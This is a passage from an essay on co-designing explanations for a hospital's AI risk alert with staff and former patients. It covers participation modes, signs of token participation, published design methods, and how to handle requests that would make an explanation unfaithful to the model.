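These studies all cover AI in general and report no separate figures for explanations, so their percentages can't be applied to explanations. The pressures on organisers probably do apply, since a short deadline or a manager's target has the same effect whatever the team is designing. Technical complexity, a common excuse for excluding participants, applies less well. It was the reason the organisers Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed mostly found model development the hardest stage to open to participants. But a hospital can change an explanation's wording, chart or reference patient without retraining its model, so it has less reason to exclude participants from those decisions.

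### Who decides what in an explanation project

The table applies the four modes to five decisions about the ward's explanation. "Team" means the hospital's designers and programmers, and "panel" means the staff and former patients.

| Decision | Consult | Include | Collaborate | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to explain the score at all | Hospital decides after a survey | Hospital decides after the panel debates its proposal | Hospital and panel must agree | Panel decides |
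| Which questions to answer | Team picks from what people said in interviews | Team picks after the panel discusses a shortlist | Both write the list and must agree on it | Panel writes the list |
| Which method to use | Team picks after asking which sample people prefer | Team picks after the panel tries a SHAP chart and a counterfactual on old cases | Both work out candidates and must agree on one | Panel picks, with a specialist to advise it |
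| Which wording to use | Team edits its draft after comments | Team picks after the panel debates three drafts | Both write the text and must agree on it | Panel writes and approves the text |
| When to withdraw the explanation | Hospital decides, and reads complaints | Hospital decides after the panel discusses its criteria | Both set the criteria, and either can suspend the explanation | Panel sets the criteria and can switch the explanation off |

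Delgado and colleagues describe collaboration as creating candidate designs to choose from, but they do not specify who chooses. The table is based on the assumption that the hospital and the panel must agree on the choice, because otherwise the hospital could discard the panel's designs as freely as it could ignore a survey.

A project can use different columns for different decisions. The hospital might consult on the method, collaborate on the wording and give the panel ownership of the decision about withdrawal. The decisions are not equally important, and those in the upper rows restrict those in the lower ones. If the team alone decides that the explanation will answer "why is this score high?", former patients who would rather know "did you use the right blood test?" can only improve the wording of an answer to a question they did not choose. If the law requires the hospital to explain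 the score, nobody in the project can make the first decision, and the hospital should say so.

Projects can easily overlook withdrawing an explanation, because the need arises after most projects have ended. The ward might need to do so if doctors kept misreading the chart, or if the hospital retrained the model and the old wording no longer fitted. Switching off only the explanation would leave the alert running, though, and the doctor would see 30% without a reason. A panel might well hesitate to withdraw the explanation in that case. The hospital should decide beforehand whether the alert would stop as well.

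People can share decisions without everyone voting on everything. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes how participatory design has traditionally divided decisions. Project leaders decide on values, the team and resources, designers make the technical decisions, and experts in the field decide matters within their expertise. Lay users exercise power by trying out prototypes, which influences what the others think. This division is practical, but if the ward copied it, the doctors would have the final say on some decisions and the former patients on none. Patients have the strongest democratic claim to a say, so they should control at least one decision, such as whether to approve the sheet that staff give to families.

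### Decisions already taken

Organisations can also use participation to legitimise decisions they have already made. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace this criticism to Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered". Their much older example is the British empire, which ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from their involvement. Corsi and colleagues cite an AI project on predicting risk in child welfare, in which caregivers and child protection workers gave their views but had no part in decisions about the model's design or use. Nobody questioned the assumption that the agency would use the model.

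Explanations are particularly suited to this use because they are the part of the system that people see. Suppose the hospital buys its alert, fixes the launch date, and then invites former patients to choose the wording of the family sheet. They may improve the sheet a great deal. But when a family later complains about the alert, the hospital can reply that patients helped to design the system. Without the panel, the hospital could not have given that answer, and the family would have been in a stronger position.

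It is hard to say how often this happens. The organisers whom Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed acknowledged that organisations' reasons for running such projects include legitimising a system and improving its performance, but most also had strong personal reasons for involving people. A sincere organiser can work for a manager who mainly wants good publicity, so an observer should look at records rather than ask about motives.

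Birhane and colleagues list 17 questions for organisers to ask themselves, including whether participants can question whether the tool should exist, how the process allows for disagreement, and whether participants can influence decisions from earlier phases. Outsiders can also use some of these questions. The table lists signs of token participation based on those questions and the concerns above, though each sign can have an innocent cause.

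| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital fixed the design or launch date before the first meeting | Contracts, project plan | Only the wording was open, and the invitation said so |
| Nobody could propose having no explanation, or no alert | Invitation, agendas | The law requires an explanation |
| Participants met once and never saw the result | Attendance records | The choice was a small one |
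| The minutes record no disagreement | Minutes, talks with participants | People did agree |
| The team adopted only the requests that cost it nothing | Record of requests | The others would have made the explanation unfaithful |
| Publicity says "co-designed", but participants cannot name anything they changed | Press releases, talks with participants | The first draft was already good |

Records of disagreements are the most informative about how much influence participants had. If a participant panel wanted to remove a bar chart, the design team wanted to keep it, and the chart was removed, the panel influenced that decision. When both wanted the same design, the outcome would look the same whether or not the panel had any power. Finding no case of the panel prevailing in a year of meetings doesn't prove that its role was token, but an observer would need further evidence before accepting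 the term "co-designed".

*The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that organisations can take up community input selectively while keeping control of the agenda and of ownership, and it proposes giving people enforceable rights rather than optional engagement. On the ward, the panel's power to block a screen could be a written rule that the hospital cannot change halfway through. Without one, the panel's influence may end when the manager who supported it leaves. Magana Arango and Shilton saw something similar in national policy when Colombia took down its AI policy website after a change of government.

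### The case for consultation

Participants who have more influence have to give more time. If the ward's panel has 13 members and meets six times for two hours, it takes up 156 hours, much of it from people who would otherwise be looking after patients. A ten-minute survey of 60 people takes ten hours in total. One of the organisers in the study by Delgado and colleagues argued that full participation would leave people no life of their own, because they would have to come to the office and make every decision with the organiser. The researchers point out that this is a caricature, but the concern about time is fair. Another organiser recommended surveys for people who did not want to keep attending workshops. Some nurses may also be happy to answer three questions about a chart but not want responsibility for it.

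Consultation can also reach many more people, including readers a small panel is likely to miss. There is a democratic objection to ownership too, because the patients who will read the sheet did not elect the panel and cannot remove it. Corsi and colleagues report a similar criticism from political science, that participants are less accountable than elected representatives. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by private bodies cannot replace democratic politics. A hospital that handed every decision to its panel would still be responsible if the explanation misled a doctor.

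Three of the interviewed organisers went further and argued that any participation is better than none. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because participation can exploit the people who take part, reinforce existing inequalities or replace something more meaningful. Their objection is weak for a quick survey about the colour of the bars, which displaces nothing, but much stronger when a survey is the hospital's only contact with patients before launch.

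Consultation is therefore a reasonable choice when a decision is small, easy to reverse, and likely to be noticed by the people it harms if it is wrong. The order of the bars on the doctor's screen meets all three conditions. The family sheet is easy to reverse, but it is not a small decision, and a family given a misleading reason has little chance of finding out. Patients should therefore share that decision, even if it takes several more meetings. The invitation should say which decisions participants will share and which they will only advise on, because people who expect a vote and discover they were giving advice have good reason not to come back.

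## Preparing and running co-design sessions

Once the hospital has told participants which decisions they will share, it still has to work with them to produce an explanation that the model can support. Four published methods together cover most of this work. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić et al., 2021) describes how to collect users' questions about a system and then choose explanations that answer them. In *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski et al., 2024), Estonian unemployment consultants spent a day with the researchers and drew their own explanation screens on paper. In *The AI-DEC* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2024), workers assembled an explanation from a deck of cards. In *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization of Machine Learning* (Benjamin, Kinkeldey et al., 2021), staff at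 a natural history institution handled printed explanations, and the researchers studied how they interpreted them.

| Study | Participants | Time and materials | Output | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Nine doctors and research nurses | Interviews of 45 to 60 minutes; a bank of 50 common questions | 54 questions, five requirements, a screen | The first screen suggested changes that nobody could make |
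| Weitz and colleagues | Five consultants and case managers, with five researchers | One day; worksheets, notes, paper screens | Ten questions, two paper prototypes | Participants lacked words for the problems and found it hard to give examples |
| Lee and colleagues | 16 workers in health care, finance and management | About an hour each; 20 cards, plus blank ones | Explanation designs from each worker | Some cards were wordy; unfamiliar systems would be harder |
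| Benjamin and colleagues | Six staff, in pairs | Three hours; transparent overlays, 81 project sheets, modelling clay | An account of how staff read four explanations | Staff used some explanations without reflection and misread others |

These methods give plenty of guidance on finding out what people need and making rough designs, but much less on the later steps. None of the four papers describes giving participants outputs known to be wrong, and none publishes a list of the requests the team refused. A hospital would have to work out those steps largely for itself.

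### Fix the decision the explanation must serve

A session should deal with one decision at a time, because a ward doctor and a patient's family need different explanations of the same score. Weitz and colleagues spent a whole morning identifying the decision their explanation had to support. Their participants used OTT, a tool that estimates an unemployed person's chance of finding a job within 180 days. In two small groups, they invented a typical colleague, mapped her working day and marked where things went wrong. She would see six to eight clients a day and send each one an updated action plan, so the explanation had to help her decide what to put in the plan and how to justify it to the client. One participant would not use OTT's predictions in a meeting because she could not explain the reasons for them. The two groups then independently chose the same problem for the afternoon: users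 did not know how to interpret what OTT showed them.

A recent medical case shows why this step is worth the time. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) examines XPRS, a tool from Seoul National University that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. The risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and XPRS uses SHAP to show how much each gene and variant contributed. The paper lists three possible uses for clinicians: explaining why a patient's genetic risk is high, recommending measures such as more frequent glucose tests, and planning closer follow-up. Contributions from individual genes clearly suit the first use. It is less obvious what they add to the other two, since the total score could justify extra tests and patients cannot change their genes.

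Beuthan and colleagues use "co-design" in an unusual sense, to mean a specialist review of a system at an early stage of its design. They followed a process called Z-Inspection, with a team of experts in ethics, law, human rights, computer science and medicine. In this process, working groups on medicine, technology, and human rights and ethics discuss scenarios of use, examine the evidence for the developers' claims, and link the problems they find to the European Union's requirements for trustworthy AI. The team then makes recommendations. Such a review can catch problems that a patient panel would probably miss, such as a conflict with Korean data protection law. But it can't show whether a patient would understand a chart of gene contributions, and the European framework itself includes stakeholder participation. A hospital could sensibly hold both specialist reviews and sessions with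 patients.

### Teach participants enough about the system

Even people who know a system well can find it hard to say what it should explain. The Estonian consultants used OTT every day, yet one said she knew what she wanted to see but struggled to give an example of how OTT should explain it. Another said they used it as a tool without analysing what it needed. The consultants also found it hard to borrow ideas from ordinary phone and computer screens because OTT seemed too complex. All 16 workers who tried the AI-DEC cards had used their workplace's system for at least three months. Four thought the cards would be difficult to use for an unfamiliar system, and three suggested starting with a short list of what the system can and cannot do.

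The most developed teaching material comes from an Austrian study. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 43 people without technical expertise to judge an algorithm that predicted job-seekers' chances of employment. The Austrian employment agency had planned to use the algorithm but put it on hold in 2021. Participants first read a mock newspaper article with arguments for and against the system. They then received four printed sheets, each answering one question, and could ask for 32 more. The sheets covered the system's data, workings, everyday use and political context, at three levels of detail.

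Letting participants choose their own level of detail caused trouble. To work out a job-seeker's exact score, they needed the precise weight of each feature, which appeared only on a more detailed sheet. One group of job counsellors and managers searched the rough version, could not see which value to use, and guessed. Another participant compared the language to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the context. A team should therefore try its teaching material on a few outsiders first. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, held 15 trial sessions before their 15 real interviews with educators. That is probably more than most hospitals could manage, but even two or three would catch the worst problems.

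Asking people to rate their own understanding is a poor way to check whether it has improved. Schmude and colleagues asked 43 people to rate their understanding from 1 to 5 before and after studying the explanations. Twenty gave the same rating both times, 12 gave a higher one the second time and 11 a lower one. Yet people whose rating had not changed said in conversation that they understood more. One said her understanding was still "good" but much better informed. People seem to judge their understanding against how much they now realise there is to know, so a lower rating can be a sign of learning.

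A better check is to have participants predict the model's output. The natural history institution had a program that grouped research projects by the words in their descriptions. After some practice with the printed explanations, each pair received two new projects and predicted which groups the program would put them in. The ward's team could similarly give the panel cards showing the breathing rate and creatinine of six past patients, ask them to rank the patients by risk, and then reveal the model's order. Anyone who had assumed that the model also uses age or a nurse's notes would learn that it doesn't.

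### Collect questions before showing answers

Liao and colleagues worked with a hospital on a tool that predicts events such as unplanned admissions. They began each interview by asking how staff already assessed risk and prevented admissions, and only then asked how AI might help. Next they asked what participants would want to understand about such a system, and what questions it would have to answer before they felt comfortable using it. It was just as important to ask why participants wanted to know and what a good answer would look like.

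The nine participants asked three to 12 questions each. All nine wanted to know why the model gave a prediction or what was putting the patient at risk. Six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four asked about performance. Nobody asked for a standard accuracy measure. Instead, they asked questions such as which patients the model might work worse for.

The follow-up questions led to five requirements, such as helping staff find the most useful next step and judge whether a particular prediction was reliable. The requirements don't match the questions one to one, because people asked "why?" for at least four different reasons, which would be lost if only the question were recorded. For example, a doctor on the ward might ask because she doubts the score, and a nurse because he wants to know what to watch overnight.

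Liao and colleagues set their priorities by counting the questions in each category. This method is simple, but it gives more weight to people who ask more questions. One participant, recruited within the company and with extensive experience of AI, asked 12 of the 54 questions (22%). Counting how many people raised each subject would give quiet and talkative participants the same weight.

A team that is short of time can instead show participants a ready-made list of questions. Liao and colleagues offer a bank of 50 questions in nine categories, and suggest that a team without access to users could go through the list on its own. The bank came from an earlier study in which designers, rather than users, supplied common user questions, so a hospital that used only this list would be relying partly on what designers at other companies think users ask.

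Examples steer people, so it matters when researchers introduce them. Lee and colleagues asked workers to pick their five most important needs from the question bank and then design with the cards, so the researchers had suggested categories before the design work began. Weitz and colleagues found that participants lacked terms for their problems and offered them five from the research literature: explainability, trust, fairness, control and ethics. This got the discussion going, but the participants had no strong opinion on fairness, and it is hard to know whether they would have raised it unprompted.

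Chen and colleagues dealt with this by running their interviews, which were about generative AI in school careers education, in three stages. Participants first described their own practice and ideas, then watched a five-minute video of possible features, and finally arranged, removed or invented features on a digital board. The researchers tracked when each idea appeared, so they could separate the ideas people brought with them from reactions to the video. But the first stage took only about five of the 45 minutes, which is very little for someone who has never thought about the subject. The ward could send its two opening questions a week earlier and ask for the answers on paper.

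### Match each question to a type of explanation

Designers and engineers then look for explanations that can answer the questions. The mapping guide by Liao and colleagues links each of their nine categories to suitable methods. The table applies part of the guide to invented questions from the ward.

| Question | Category in the guide | Explanation that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why is his score so high? | Why | Feature attribution, a rule, or similar past patients |
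| Why did my other patient get no alert? | Why not | The changes that would have triggered one, or typical patients who had one |
| What would bring him below 20%? | How to be that | Counterfactual explanation |
| What if his creatinine were normal? | What if | The recalculated score, 16% |
| Does it work for dialysis patients? | Performance | Test results, known weaknesses, uncertainty for each score |
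| Whose records did it learn from? | Data | A description of the training data |
| Did it use the right blood test? | No obvious place | A list of the inputs, with their times and sources |

The last row matters because patients and families may well ask that question. The guide's "data" category covers the records used to train the model, not the values the model used for one person. Liao and colleagues built the guide around tools that give predictions or recommendations to help users make decisions, so it suits a doctor better than a patient's son. They present it only as a suggestion and say that teams may need new categories.

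Convenience also affects which explanation method is matched to each question. For "why" questions, the team could have used SHAP or a similar method, but chose another way of calculating feature importance because it could reuse code from an earlier project. The hospital's model was also fixed by then, which ruled out methods that need a simpler model. If the ward collects its questions before it buys or trains a model, they can influence the choice of model too.

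Liao and colleagues assign this step to designers and engineers alone. That fits user-centred design, but if a panel shares the choice of method, its members have to take part, though they don't need to understand the algorithms. An engineer can show them two printed answers to the same question about the same patient, a SHAP chart and a counterfactual, and ask which would have helped.

### Build rough prototypes

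A prototype should be simple enough that participants don't mind discarding it. The Estonian consultants worked on paper, starting from a copy of the existing OTT screen. Each group drew a first version, showed it to the other, and revised it the same afternoon. Both groups wanted a pop-up that explained a factor only when the user clicked on it, with a suggestion for the client that the user could add to the action plan with one more click. Both also independently chose text over charts. They said their software already showed them plenty of graphics, and they could read text faster and copy it into other documents. Their preference differed from that of the hospital staff who liked simple bar charts, and a team that had copied the hospital display would have missed it.

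The consultants also wrote sample sentences, one of which said that a client without a driving licence in a rural area would find it harder to get a job because fewer workplaces were within reach. That is probably true, and a client would understand it. But OTT combines many decision trees fitted to past records, so it might show that the missing licence lowered the estimate, while the reason about distance came from the consultants. The researchers left open whether showing that reason on screen would be faithful to the model, pending a later check with OTT's developers.

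Cards give people a starting point when a blank sheet is too daunting. The AI-DEC deck has seven cards for an explanation's content, such as counterfactuals and examples, seven for its form, such as lists and diagrams, and three for its timing. Three more cover direction, meaning whether the user only receives the explanation, can reply to it or shares it with colleagues. Each set also has a blank "design your own" card. Workers combined cards from the four sets and then described how the resulting explanation would fit into their work.

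Some of the designs would have been hard to foresee. A radiologist designed one explanation for experts, with a short ranked list of alternatives, and another for trainees, with causes, examples and a chance to ask further questions. A crew member at a chain that schedules shifts automatically wanted the system to explain what it had done and where it was stuck, so that staff could step in. Asking only about charts would not have revealed that the health workers generally designed explanations to improve their performance, whereas those in management, whose systems left them little to decide, wanted more control over their work.

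Thirteen of the 16 workers said the cards helped turn vague preferences into practical designs. This is encouraging, but they were speaking to the team that made the cards, and the study did not compare the deck with a plain interview. The cards also contain the researchers' own ideas about what an explanation can be. Four health workers chose endorsements and badges because agreement among colleagues helps build trust in their workplace. A badge might make the ward's doctors trust the alert more without giving them any information about the patient. The deck also does not show whether the system can produce what a worker has assembled, so an engineer should check the designs before anyone becomes attached to them.

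### Try the prototypes on real outputs, including errors

Real outputs are messier than invented examples. An explanation written for an imaginary patient usually makes sense because its author made up the patient to suit it. At the natural history institution, staff worked with real output, a printed map on which the program had placed their own 81 research projects by theme. They laid four transparent sheets over the map. Two showed the words that had most influenced the position of a project or group, one coloured the groups, and one used shades of grey to show how well each project fitted its group.

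Staff misread the map even though the researchers had held workshops, interviewed staff and tested paper designs before building it. They thought it showed how things really were, when the program was only suggesting similarities that might lead to cooperation. The researchers learned why from the overlays. Participants used the influential words to finish their tasks but hardly reflected on them. One objected that "zoology" should not appear in two groups, because at this institution zoology was a department and not just a word. Others searched the coloured groups for departments and hierarchies. When Benjamin and colleagues later asked the pairs to model the institution's research in clay and string, one pair took ten seconds to choose the organisation chart.

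The grey sheet worked best because it got people talking about where the program was unsure. But two of the three pairs thought the light areas marked the most important projects in a group, when they marked only the best fit. If asked only whether the sheet was useful, those pairs might well have said yes.

The ward could bring 12 old cases with the patients' names removed: four correct alerts, three false alarms, three patients who deteriorated without an alert, and two whose score used a wrong blood result. Participants would say what they would do in each case before hearing what happened. If the screen makes a false alarm look as convincing as a correct alert, the panel should see that before it approves the wording. Cases that the model got right produce the neatest explanations, so it would be easy to make the mistake of choosing only those. As with a hand-picked panel, these cases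 can reveal faults but not how common they are.

### Record what the team adopted or refused

The Estonian team did not audio-record the workshop itself, because it thought people would talk more freely without a recording. Instead, an observer and two moderators took notes on identical sheets. Not recording may have been wise, since participants were discussing their clients. However, the paper attributes remarks from the workshop to a group rather than a person, so readers cannot tell whether one consultant supplied most of the ideas. Writing a participant number beside each idea would have kept that information without a recording.

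The hospital project shows why teams also need to record how they responded to each request. Some staff had asked in which situations the model was less reliable. The engineers thought they could write a general description of its limits but doubted that it would apply widely or be much use, so the team decided to show the model's uncertainty with each prediction. This may be a good substitute, but it doesn't tell staff in which situations the model is less reliable. A model can report low uncertainty and still be wrong about a kind of patient that was rare in its training data, and a participant who had asked about such patients would want to know why the screen didn't mention them.

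A log for the ward might look like this, with invented entries.

| Request | When it came up | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the time of each blood test | Before any example | Adopted | It exposes old results |
| Remove the bar chart | After seeing the chart | Adopted | Two nurses read the bars as the patient's actual values |
| Say which patients the score suits badly | Before any example | Partly adopted, for dialysis patients | There were too few past cases to check other groups |
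| Say that slowing his breathing will cut the risk | While discussing a counterfactual | Refused | The model does not estimate the effects of treatment |

The second column uses the idea from Chen and colleagues. If nearly every adopted request came up after participants had seen the team's examples, the participants mostly edited the team's design. The last entry is a request the model can't support. An engineer should explain why to the panel in person, since someone may know a better way to meet the same need.

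### Return with a revision

Of the four methods, only the question-driven process describes taking a later version back to the same people. The team's first screen listed the changes that would most reduce a patient's predicted risk, including changes to mood disorders and to past emergency visits, which nobody can undo. The team caught this problem before any user saw the screen by checking it against the requirement to help staff find the most useful next step. The designers also remembered a participant who had said of impractical advice, "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July."

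The engineers then stopped the method from suggesting factors that people cannot change. With help from health care experts, the team linked other factors to practical resources. A risk of pneumonia led to information about a vaccine and a way to order it, and smoking led to programmes for quitting. This advice is sensible, but it is based on medical knowledge, not on the model. The designers showed the design to the same participants and passed their comments to the engineers. Liao and colleagues omit the final system and the last round of user research for proprietary reasons, so it is unclear whether staff found the revision better.

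The ward should plan at least two sessions, with enough time between them for an engineer to check what the model can support. Weitz and colleagues also recommend talking to the developers before the workshop, because participants kept running into design decisions that nobody present could explain. The team can start the second session with the log, so that participants see that the hospital refused two of their requests, and why, and can challenge the reasons. If they saw only a finished screen, they would have to guess what became of their ideas.

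### Groups, single interviews and dominant voices

Most of these steps can be done with individuals or groups, and the choice affects whose views are heard. *Better Together?* compares the two, with 31 participants working in eight groups of three to five and 12 working alone with a researcher. All used the explanations to answer four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald, such as whether he could appeal, and to decide whether the employment agency should use the algorithm.

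| | Groups | Single interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 | 12 |
| Time for the four questions | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Participants with a university education | About half | 11 of 12 |
| Calculated Harald's exact chance of a job | No group | Often |
| Changed their private vote on using the algorithm | 11 of 31 | 2 of 12 |

People working alone generally answered more of the questions correctly and asked for at least as many explanation sheets as whole groups did. Schmude and colleagues suggest that working alone helped them concentrate. This is plausible, but they also had a third more time for the questions and far more of them had been to university, so the study can't show that working alone caused the difference. Several of them missed having other people to talk to, and one said that making up your own mind was both the advantage and the disadvantage.

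Groups were better at bringing in other views. In one group, a participant who had first supported the algorithm read how it weighted people's characteristics and objected that it favoured men and counted caring duties only against women. Three of the four members changed their answer from yes to no. This outspoken participant improved the discussion by drawing on the explanations, though Schmude and colleagues wonder what would have happened if the same person had argued for the algorithm.

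Another group moved in the opposite direction, towards accepting the algorithm. Three of its four members, all retired, opposed it at first. The fourth preferred it to a counsellor who might dislike you, and another member thought it was coming whether they liked it or not. They agreed to it one by one, and the last said, "I say 'yes' but I'm leaning towards 'no'." Minutes that recorded only the result would have shown a unanimous decision and left out this reservation.

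The two groups of job-seekers had the most trouble, although the algorithm would have affected them most directly. Some stopped working on the questions, and one woman said she was "too stupid for that". Others said everything had already been said. Schmude and colleagues blame the material, which made important information hard to find, and the group, which did not encourage people who were struggling. They propose involving such people in designing the explanations in future.

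Participants also voted privately on coloured slips, before they studied the explanations and again after the group's decision. In one of the job-seekers' groups, four of the five first voted yes. The group then decided against the algorithm, but three still voted yes in private. Groups could attach conditions to their decisions, which might explain some of the difference between the group's decision and the private votes. Even so, anyone who heard only the group's decision would have misjudged what most of its members thought.

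Schmude and colleagues recommend combining individual and group settings. On the ward, participants could first read the material and write down their questions alone, perhaps with help from someone who did not build the model. They could then meet in small groups, with nurses and patients separate from the consultants, before everyone comes together to compare prototypes. Asking one person to argue against the favourite design would make it easier for others to disagree. Each panel member could also record their own view on a slip before and after the panel votes on a screen. If the panel approves the screen but most of the slips are marked "no", the hospital should find out why before the screen goes live.

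## When users' requests conflict with how the model works

A panel can unanimously approve an explanation that misdescribes the model, even in a private vote, because participants can see the wording and the chart but not the computation. Granting some of their requests would make the explanation false, so the design team needs a way to recognise those requests.

### Plausible and faithful

An explanation can seem plausible to its reader but be unfaithful to the model, or be faithful but seem implausible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give a wrong answer and faithfully explain how it got there, or give a convincing explanation that omits what produced the answer. Any doctor on the ward who had seen the creatinine result would accept "his score is high because his kidneys are failing". If the model had ignored creatinine, that explanation would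 be unfaithful, but nobody could tell from reading it.

Design sessions work well for testing plausibility but not faithfulness, which requires someone to change an input, rerun the model and check whether the score changes as the explanation implies. Participants are more likely to say "that makes no sense" or "why is that there?", and the easiest way to satisfy them is to remove whatever prompted the comment. After a few rounds, the screen may show mostly what doctors already believed. This is an argument about incentives rather than a measured effect, and much depends on the team, since the same comment could lead an engineer to examine the model.

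Hospital staff mainly want explanations so that they can check the model's output, and an odd item in an explanation can alert them to an error. This check works only if the explanation accurately reflects how the model works. If the design team has removed everything clinicians found odd, the explanation will look right to them whatever the model does.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) asked 15 German cardiovascular professionals to compare three explanations of the same patient's risk: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and an if-then rule. Most preferred the SHAP chart because of its graphics. Their preference helps in choosing a format, but they might have liked a chart with the wrong values just as much.

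### What clinicians and developers wanted in Zurich

In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) studied this conflict in a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich. Clinicians and developers there were designing a system to predict whether patients with bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm would develop delayed cerebral ischaemia (a dangerous loss of blood supply to the brain) within 48 hours.

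The study ran from October 2020 to December 2021. First, 95 doctors and nurses answered an online survey. Three clinicians and three developers then joined a focus group, and the researchers held 11 interviews. In seven of these, clinicians thought aloud while looking at a prototype. The paper's total of 112 participants is the sum of these numbers, so it may count some people twice. Only four participants were developers, and most of the clinicians took part only in the survey. The three differences that Bienefeld and colleagues report come from the interviews, so they reflect the views of a few people in one hospital.

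The developers and clinicians first differed over the purpose of an explanation. The developers displayed Shapley values because they wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, but the clinicians wanted to know whether the result was clinically plausible. One senior doctor accepted the bar chart of risks known at admission, but said of the heatmap of changing blood results, "I don't need to know all this." The doctor wanted to see what staff had done on the day the risk peaked and whether the patient had gone on to develop the condition, and also asked whether mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull, would reduce the risk.

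Developers relied on the data, while clinicians relied on the patient in front of them. If a patient could no longer move his arm, for example, that might matter a great deal, but the system would have no record of it. A junior doctor asked for a way to enter such findings and combine them with the other data.

The third difference, already mentioned, was between discovering new knowledge and confirming existing knowledge. Clinicians said they would trust the model only if it relied on evidence from clinical studies. One doctor saw that a high white blood cell count had raised the risk and wondered whether this was a random correlation. Another found it hard to trust a model that kept pointing to creatinine without support in the literature, but added that if the machine was right, they would have discovered a new biomarker.

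The team could add the requested timeline of scans and treatments without changing the model, but combining arm weakness with the score would take a new model. Clinicians cannot use the existing model to answer the question about mannitol because it learned only correlations. Bienefeld and colleagues warn that a what-if tool could lead clinicians to mistake a lower score for a lower risk.

The doubts about white blood cells and creatinine were reasonable too. The model had learned from only 143 patients and selected its inputs from about 60 candidates, so it could easily have picked up a chance pattern. Testing the pattern on other patients would show whether it had. Removing the two items from the screen would have made the doctors more comfortable, but it would not have changed the score.

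Bienefeld and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias when clinicians trust a plausible result without understanding how the model reached it. They cite a study by Henry and colleagues of an early-warning system for sepsis. Clinicians trusted its alerts only once symptoms had appeared, so the alerts were deliberately delayed, which defeats much of the purpose of an early warning.

### Hiding the hour

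Suppose another hospital's model has a baseline risk of 10% and gives one patient a score of 42%. The SHAP values add up to the 32-point difference: f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where f(x) is the patient's score, φ₀ is the baseline, and each other φ is one input's contribution.

| Input | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply | +14 |
| Age | +9 |
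| Hour at which staff ordered the blood test | +8 |
| Heart rate | +5 |
| Ward | −4 |
| Total | +32 |

In a design session, clinicians ask the team to hide the hour, saying that it has nothing to do with the patient's illness and that they cannot do anything about it. They may be right on both points, but the hour made the third largest contribution to the model's prediction.

The hour may matter because staff who order a blood test at three in the morning tend to be worried about the patient already. If so, the score partly reflects their concern. If the hospital introduced routine tests at that hour, scores would rise for patients who were no sicker than before. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite a similar real case, in which a sepsis model turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow rather than the disease process.

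The table compares five responses to the request.

| Response | What the doctor sees | Faithfulness | Chance of spotting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hour | Five items that sum to 32 | All contributions shown | Best |
| Hide it | Four items that sum to 24, though the score rose by 32 | Each figure is right, but a quarter of the rise is missing | Poor, since she would have to add up the figures |
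| Hide it and scale up the rest | Lactate +18.7, age +12, heart rate +6.7, ward −5.3 | Every figure is wrong | Almost none |
| Show "other factors +8" | Five items that sum to 32, one of them unnamed | Correct but vague | Fair, if she can tap to see what the factors are |
| Retrain without the hour | A new score with new contributions | Can be complete, for the new model | Good for the old flaw, but other inputs may bring it back |

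Scaling up the other items is the worst response because the numbers still add up, so nothing looks wrong. A team could do this by accident by charting the visible factors as shares of 100%.

"Other factors" is a fair label for several small contributions, but it can hide large ones. If the team put the ward in the same group as the hour, the label would read "+4", because the ward's −4 would cancel half of the hour's +8. A sensible limit is to group only contributions that are smaller, ignoring sign, than every contribution on display. The hour would not qualify while the screen showed heart rate at +5.

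Only retraining gives the clinicians a score that doesn't depend on the hour, which may be what they really want. The new score might not be 34%, because subtracting 8 from the old score doesn't show what a different model would compute. The hospital would have to test the new model's accuracy and choose its alert threshold again. The new model might also get some of the same information from another input. For instance, if one ward orders most of the night-time tests, the ward could partly indicate the hour.

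Keeping the hour on the screen does not guarantee that anyone will notice the problem. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations reduced their diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The hospital should therefore look for such shortcuts itself and treat the vigilance of ward staff as a backup.

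### The objection that the methods are unreliable

The example assumed that +8 was the correct figure for the hour. If the method for calculating contributions is unreliable, participants could spend months improving the presentation of wrong numbers. Afroogh and colleagues raise a broader version of this objection to the proposal that experts check AI explanations, arguing that checking an unfaithful explanation only produces "expert-endorsed misinformation". In the ward example, the panel's approval would make a misleading screen more convincing.

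Many explanation methods use a second, simpler model to describe the original. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would never have been a black box and would not need an explanation. If it doesn't match, they argue, the explanation is incomplete or unfaithful, and somebody has to explain how the two models differ, which takes a third model, and so on. They also argue that detailed explanations are too complex for most users, while simple ones misrepresent the model.

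They are right that a panel's vote cannot make an explanation faithful, but incomplete explanations differ from false ones more than the dilemma suggests. The +8 can correctly measure how much one input moved one score relative to a stated baseline, even though it explains little about how the model works. For models built from decision trees, software can calculate SHAP values exactly, as Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Quality Without Usefulness*. The choice of baseline still matters, but the team can state it on the screen.

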